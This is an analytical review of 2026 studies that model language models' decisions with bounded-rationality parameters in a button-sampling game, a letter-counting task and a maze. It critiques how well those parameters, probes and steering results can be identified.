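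Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than the rival idea that people assign probabilities to logically impossible situations. He sees no plausible candidate for the impossible situation the chess player would have had in mind. But he considers existing fragmentation models too crude, because the ones he knows of don't explain why people can often combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, yet fail with seven or eight. People may also fail because they stored information in the wrong format or indexed it poorly. He suspects that such details may have no simple description at the level of belief. If so, a good theory of thinking would have to address how the particular reasoner stores and retrieves what it knows.

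## Do models of limited rationality explain how language models reason?

In three studies from 2026, researchers described language models' choices with simple models of imperfect decision-making. These decision models have a few parameters for how an agent weighs evidence, what it wants and how reliably it acts on both. If the parameter values change sensibly when a language model is allowed to reason, they may show what the reasoning improves. But quite different values can predict the same choices.

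### Gathering evidence and using it

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. The player has four buttons that show red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three unavailable in any round. The player then names the biased button, and only this final answer counts.

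Each red multiplies the odds that the pressed button, rather than any given other button, is the biased one by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. After four reds from button A and no other evidence, the odds of A against each alternative are 10.5 to 1, so A has a probability of 10.5 / 13.5 = 0.78. The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button is currently most probable and to name the most probable one at the end. This succeeds in 67.8% of games.

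The 46 people who finished the experiment succeeded about 61% of the time, as did the best language model. To locate the errors, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have been right using the evidence each player had gathered. The sampling loss is how far this rate falls below 67.8%, and the inference loss is how far the player's actual success rate falls below the perfect reasoner's.

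Raising reasoning effort from low to high in eight reasoning models cut the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points and the sampling loss by 3.0. At high effort, the models lost 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference, while people lost 1.5 through sampling and 5.8 through inference.

Part of this contrast may come from the game, in which careless final choices increase loss more than careless sampling does. When the researchers made a simulated optimal player's final choices depend less on the evidence, its inference loss rose by 39 points. Doing the same to its sampling choices raised the sampling loss by only 7. Proportional reductions are a fairer comparison, and they are also larger for inference. If the averages cover the same eight models, reasoning removed about 79% of the inference loss and 37% of the sampling loss. Lack of effort doesn't explain the smaller improvement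 in sampling, at least in gpt-oss-20b, which spent more tokens on sampling than on the final decision.

### Memory, strategy, bias and unavailable buttons

The behavioural model starts from the perfect player's beliefs and lets an agent depart from them in four ways. The first is memory. When the agent chooses after round t, the evidence from round u has the weight

exp(−r(t − u)) if r > 0, or exp(r(u − 1)) if r < 0.

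When r (β in the paper) is 0, all the evidence counts equally. A positive r makes the agent forgetful. At r = 0.5, for example, evidence from five rounds ago has only 8% of the weight of the latest evidence. A negative r makes the agent stubborn, so early evidence counts most.

Strategy concerns how sharply choices follow belief. The agent names button a at the end with probability

p(a) ∝ ω(a) exp(κ h(a)),

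where h(a) is the remembered evidence for a, on a logarithmic scale, and ω(a) is the agent's bias towards that button. This is the choice rule with an inverse temperature again, with κ in place of β and log belief as the utility. With perfect memory and no bias, an agent with κ = 0 ignores the evidence, one with κ = 1 names each button as often as it believes in it, and one with a very large κ always names the favourite. A similar parameter governs sampling. Choice bias also includes a tendency to press the same button again, and occlusion awareness measures how well the agent avoids buttons that are unavailable.

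With more reasoning, r usually moved towards zero and κ increased. The language models also tended to repeat themselves less and avoid unavailable buttons more, but kept some of their bias. Across the language models, κ alone accounted for 63% of the variance in inference loss.

In simulated games, the fitted model reproduced the agents' inference losses closely (a correlation of 0.95) and their sampling losses less well (0.75). It also predicted held-out choices better than a frequency baseline for all 38 agents, including people and the optimal player. But that baseline is built from how often an agent makes each choice, so it presumably ignores the evidence in the current game. Beating it shows that the evidence helps to predict choices, which many rival accounts would also imply. A harder test would compare the model with an agent that simply counts reds, or one that remembers only its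 last few presses.

The fit is still more informative than solving for β from a single rise in belief, because one κ must fit games of every length from 2 to 15 rounds. But the researchers fitted each effort level separately, so the fit doesn't test whether a given amount of thought produces a given κ.

### What κ and r leave open

Suppose a player names A in 52% of games after four reds. Its belief in A may be 0.78 and its κ 0.5, because √10.5 = 3.24 and 3.24 / 6.24 = 0.52. Or it may underrate the evidence, as if each red multiplied the odds by 1.34 instead of 1.8. Its belief in A would then be 0.52, and it would choose in proportion to that belief (κ = 1). Halving the logarithm of every piece of evidence has the same effect as halving κ, so final choices in this game can't distinguish the two explanations. Guiomar and colleagues interpret a higher κ as a sharper mapping from belief to choice,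 but it could equally reflect a stronger belief. Asking the players for probabilities would help show which is right.

The memory parameter, r, is hard to estimate when κ is close to zero, because an agent's choices can't show how it remembers evidence it doesn't use. Guiomar and colleagues therefore advise caution about r for agents that choose almost at random. In an earlier version of their fits, gpt-oss-20b at low effort had an r of −0.40, which would make it stubborn, and a κ of 0.026. Ignoring bias, four reds would raise its chance of naming A from 25% to about 26% with that κ.

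They also studied activations in this same model. In one example game, the evidence shifted from favoring C to favoring A around round 11. At high effort, the activations soon moved from a pattern typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A, while at low effort they stayed near the C pattern. The researchers say this matches the fitted memory. However, the activations came from layer 1 of 24 and from the last five tokens of the reasoning, where the model may have just written the letter of its choice, so they may reflect little more than that letter.

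### The weight of each letter

A single memory parameter can only make the weights rise or fall steadily over a game. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) instead estimated a separate weight for each position. They showed models one letter per conversational turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. They filled in the reply WAIT after every letter but the last, so the model saw the whole sequence before answering. The model then answered from the same history, either directly or after thinking.

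Code each letter as x = +1 for one target, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else. The regression predicts the difference y between the model's final scores for the two targets:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + ε

Here b is a constant, ε is the error and w_i is the integration weight of position i. For someone who counts correctly, all the weights are equal.

Averaged across seven models, direct answers gave the correct letter no more probability than an uninformed guess would in most conditions, as measured by log loss. The weights were slightly raised for the first letters, low for most of the sequence, and by far the highest for the last letters. Thinking improved the answers and made the weights nearly uniform. Only the shapes of the two weight profiles can be compared, because more decisive answers raise all the weights. None of the models uses more than 12 billion parameters per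 token, so larger models might count better without thinking.

Xue and colleagues say the weights describe the model's behaviour and do not estimate an internal counter. Suppose a letter ten turns from the end has half the weight of the last one. It may have faded from a running total, or the model may have given it less weight when it arrived. The model could have done this because every message stated the current step and the total, as in "Step 30/40". Stopping some sequences without warning would help distinguish the two explanations. If the thirtieth letter has full weight when the sequence ends there unexpectedly, but half when it continues to forty, its influence must have declined afterwards.

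The model may also not keep a running total. It could attend to the earlier letters only when it has to answer, and mostly to the latest ones. An unexpected stop wouldn't rule this out, but a probe for the running count at each turn might, as Xue and colleagues suggest.

They did record attention at the final answer in four of the models. Even after the models had reasoned, their attention to the original letters was concentrated on the first and last ones, although the weights had become almost equal. In selected examples, the models went through the letters again in their reasoning and wrote down counts, then attended partly to those counts when giving the final answer. This suggests that the models do the counting in the text of their reasoning. To confirm this, researchers would have to alter the written counts and check whether the answer changes to match.

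The uneven weights also complicate the memory results from the button game. An agent that gives extra weight to both the earliest and the latest evidence doesn't fit either label. If these two effects cancelled out, fitting a single memory parameter, r, could give a value near zero and make the agent's memory look perfect.

### Does the length of reasoning suit the problem?

In the counting task, the models' reasoning was much longer when there were more letters, but only slightly shorter when the more frequent letter had a larger lead. The prompt gave the rough share of each target letter, so the models could have taken the expected difficulty into account.

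This is close to what one would expect from a sensible counter. An exact count of 40 letters takes about 40 steps whatever the margin, but checking the result is more useful when the counts are close. With 21 letters against 19, mistaking one target for the other once can produce a tie, while with 24 against 16, the same letter is still ahead after three such mistakes. Whether the models checked the right amount depends on how bad a wrong answer is relative to using an extra token, which the experiment did not specify.

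Xue and colleagues apply a stricter standard. People and animals make frequent operations automatic to avoid repeating the effort, and on this view a language model shouldn't need hundreds of tokens to count. To test whether experience would help, the researchers had models play ten games in one conversation, answering directly and being told after each game whether they were right. The models grew more confident but gave less probability to the correct answer, and the weight of the final letter increased. This shows only that ten rounds of right-or-wrong feedback don't teach direct counting. The conversation also grew longer with each game, and the models received no training.

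### Beliefs and values in a maze

The button and counting studies didn't measure the models' beliefs independently of their choices. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did, using gpt-oss-20b. The model moved through a 9 × 9 text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole maze, reasoned and chose one of four directions. The researchers compared this choice with the one it made when forced to move without reasoning.

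They took beliefs from probes, which estimated the probability q(s) of each possible state s: the agent's cell, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated values by inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from an agent's actions to what it seems to want. If g(s, a) is the value of the state that move a leads to from s, their model says that

p(a | s) ∝ exp(β g(s, a)),

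with β fixed at 1. Fitting the model means finding values that make the observed moves as likely as possible.

The belief-action gap is how much expected value the chosen move gives up compared with the best move under the decoded belief:

R = max_a Σ q(s) g(s, a) − Σ q(s) g(s, chosen move)

A second quantity, I, is how much the agent would gain on average by learning its true state before choosing. The table shows both quantities across 3,194 decisions and the 762 decisions in states the probes had not seen in training.

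| | All, before reasoning | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the model's moves agreed better with its decoded beliefs, but those beliefs were less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

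However, a less precise probe can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose the agent is in one of two cells. Going up is worth 2 in the first cell, going right is worth 1 in the second, and the other moves are worth nothing. The agent goes right. If the probe gives the first cell a probability of 0.8, going up has an expected value of 1.6 and going right 0.2, so the gap is 1.4. Now suppose the agent's move and its values stay the same, but the probe becomes less precise and gives each cell a probability of 0.5. The expected values are then 1.0 and 0.5, so the gap falls to 0.5, and the value of knowing the state rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

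In new states, the probes' top choice for the agent's location was correct 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The model probably didn't lose track of the location, since the maze and the agent's position were in the prompt throughout. When researchers asked it directly about neighbouring walls in 33 states where it had made mistakes, the most common of its ten answers to each question was correct 97% of the time. The probes used after reasoning read only the last three reasoning tokens, which may contain more information about the chosen move than about the agent's location.

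### Two value models, two yardsticks

Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, which is a further problem for the comparison. The "before" values came from activations at the end of the prompt and the moves the model made without reasoning. The "after" values came from activations at the end of the reasoning and the moves that followed it. On new states, the "before" values predicted 29.2% of moves and the "after" values predicted 45.2%, compared with 25% for a random guess.

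With β fixed at 1, the size of the fitted values depends partly on how predictable the moves are, so the gaps of 0.467 in one set of values and 0.268 in the other aren't in the same units. Doubling all the values would double the gap without changing how the moves rank. The researchers report that the gap also fell at other settings of β, but changing β affects both sets of values together. Dividing R by R + I removes the units. This ratio falls from 69% to 46% over all the decisions and from 45% to 30% in new states, so the decline isn't only due to scale.

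But the values are also fitted to make the model's own moves look good, so a better fit tends to shrink the gap. An agent that consistently headed for the wrong cell could have no gap at all. The gap may therefore have declined because reasoning brought the moves into line with stable preferences, or because moves made after reasoning are easier to fit.

Researchers could score both sets of moves with both sets of values as one check. More simply, they could score both sets of moves by the remaining distance to the goal, since the shortest route from every cell is known. However, this would measure how well the model pursues the task rather than what it prefers.

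### How a move becomes settled

For 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues also forced a move at up to 80 points in each chain of thought. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through. Before that point, the preferred move changed six times on average. The probability of the eventual move rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Choices in a maze, like many answers to questions, tend to settle well before the text ends.

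In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a commitment in the text, the forced move nearly always settled before that commitment, typically by 523 tokens. Their definition tends to date the commitment late, because it requires a concluding sentence that names the final move and no later sentence that mentions a different one. A model that announces its choice and then double-checks the alternatives therefore counts as undecided.

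To see whether changes of move followed changes of belief, they asked the model six questions about its current state at points along the chain, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times in this sample, but in only 14 of those cases did any of the six answers change between right and wrong. The model was therefore probably not mostly correcting mistakes about its surroundings. Its belief about which route was shorter may still have changed, since the six questions didn't cover that. In three decisions, the model moved in a direction that its answers correctly identified as blocked. But it gave those answers in a separate run, so the information may not have played any part in the original decision.

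The researchers then tried to change the move by giving the model one maze position with reasoning taken from another. The forced move mostly followed the transplanted reasoning. The move that matched this reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the actual position. Adding one sentence that endorsed the second-favourite move switched the choice every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when it was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Since the model had to answer immediately, it may have been copying the latest recommendation, as small models copied a wrong answer line in earlier experiments.

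Changing the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning did much less. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations in this window with those from another decision redirected 20.8% of choices at the best layer. Okcu and colleagues chose this site because a probe could predict from it how decided the model was. That is different from which move the model will choose, which makes the failure to steer its choice less surprising. The model could also still use all the earlier text.

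### A wrong belief, a different value or a noisier choice?

All these fits face a version of the same problem. Suppose an agent may bet on 120 being the answer to a sum, gaining G if it is right and losing L if it is wrong. Let q be its belief in 120 and λ how heavily it counts losses relative to gains. Under the usual choice rule, the log odds that it takes the bet are

β [qG − λ(1 − q)L].

An agent that takes an even bet (G = L = 1) 73% of the time could have any of the parameters in this invented table, which also gives the predicted rates for two other bets.

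| Agent | Even bet on 120 | Bet on 120, loss doubled | Even bet against 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.75, β = 2, λ = 1 | 73% | 62% | 27% |
| Weaker belief and less noise: 0.6, β = 5, λ = 1 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| Stronger belief and fear of loss: 0.9, β = 2, λ = 4 | 73% | 55% | under 1% |

Doubling the loss in the even bet on 120 picks out the agent with the weak belief, and offering the opposite bet picks out the one that fears losses. Watching the original bet a thousand times wouldn't distinguish these agents. Smolin and Wilder's varied requests about each case served a similar purpose. By contrast, the button game always gave 100 points for a right answer and took away 100 for a wrong one. Varying the payoffs in that game with the evidence fixed would show whether κ responds to the stakes, and varying the evidence with the payoffs fixed would show how beliefs change. Researchers would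 still have to fix either the scale of the values or β by convention, because doubling all the values and halving β never changes a choice.

In the maze, even beliefs and values are hard to separate. A cell's value depends partly on its distance from the goal, which is a fact about the maze that the model may have to work out. If the model finds a shorter route while reasoning, the fitted values change even though its goal is the same. Moving the goal without changing the walls would help separate the two, because a model that has learned the maze's layout should adjust its values for every cell at once.

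Games raise the same question about depth of reasoning. Suppose everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. In level-k models, a level-0 player picks at random and averages 50. A level-1 player expects this and names 33, and a level-2 player expects 33 and names 22. But someone who names 33 may also have expected an average of 33 and forgotten to take two-thirds of it, so a researcher can't tell from the number alone whether the player's belief was shallow or the player failed to act on a deeper one. A language model's chain of thought could distinguish the two cases if it states the expected average and the model uses what it writes. A researcher could test whether the model uses the stated average by changing it from 50 to 33 and checking whether the answer drops to 22.

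In reasoning models, the source of the noise also matters. At the last point measured in each maze decision, the forced move matched the model's eventual move in all 1,276 cases. The preceding text therefore almost completely determined the final choice, and most of the randomness must have entered while the model was writing. Fitting a softmax rule to many separate chains would make such a model look like a noisy chooser, even if it acts reliably on beliefs that differ from chain to chain. Repeating the final choice from one finished chain, and comparing the results with choices from fresh chains, would distinguish noise in the final choice from variation between chains.
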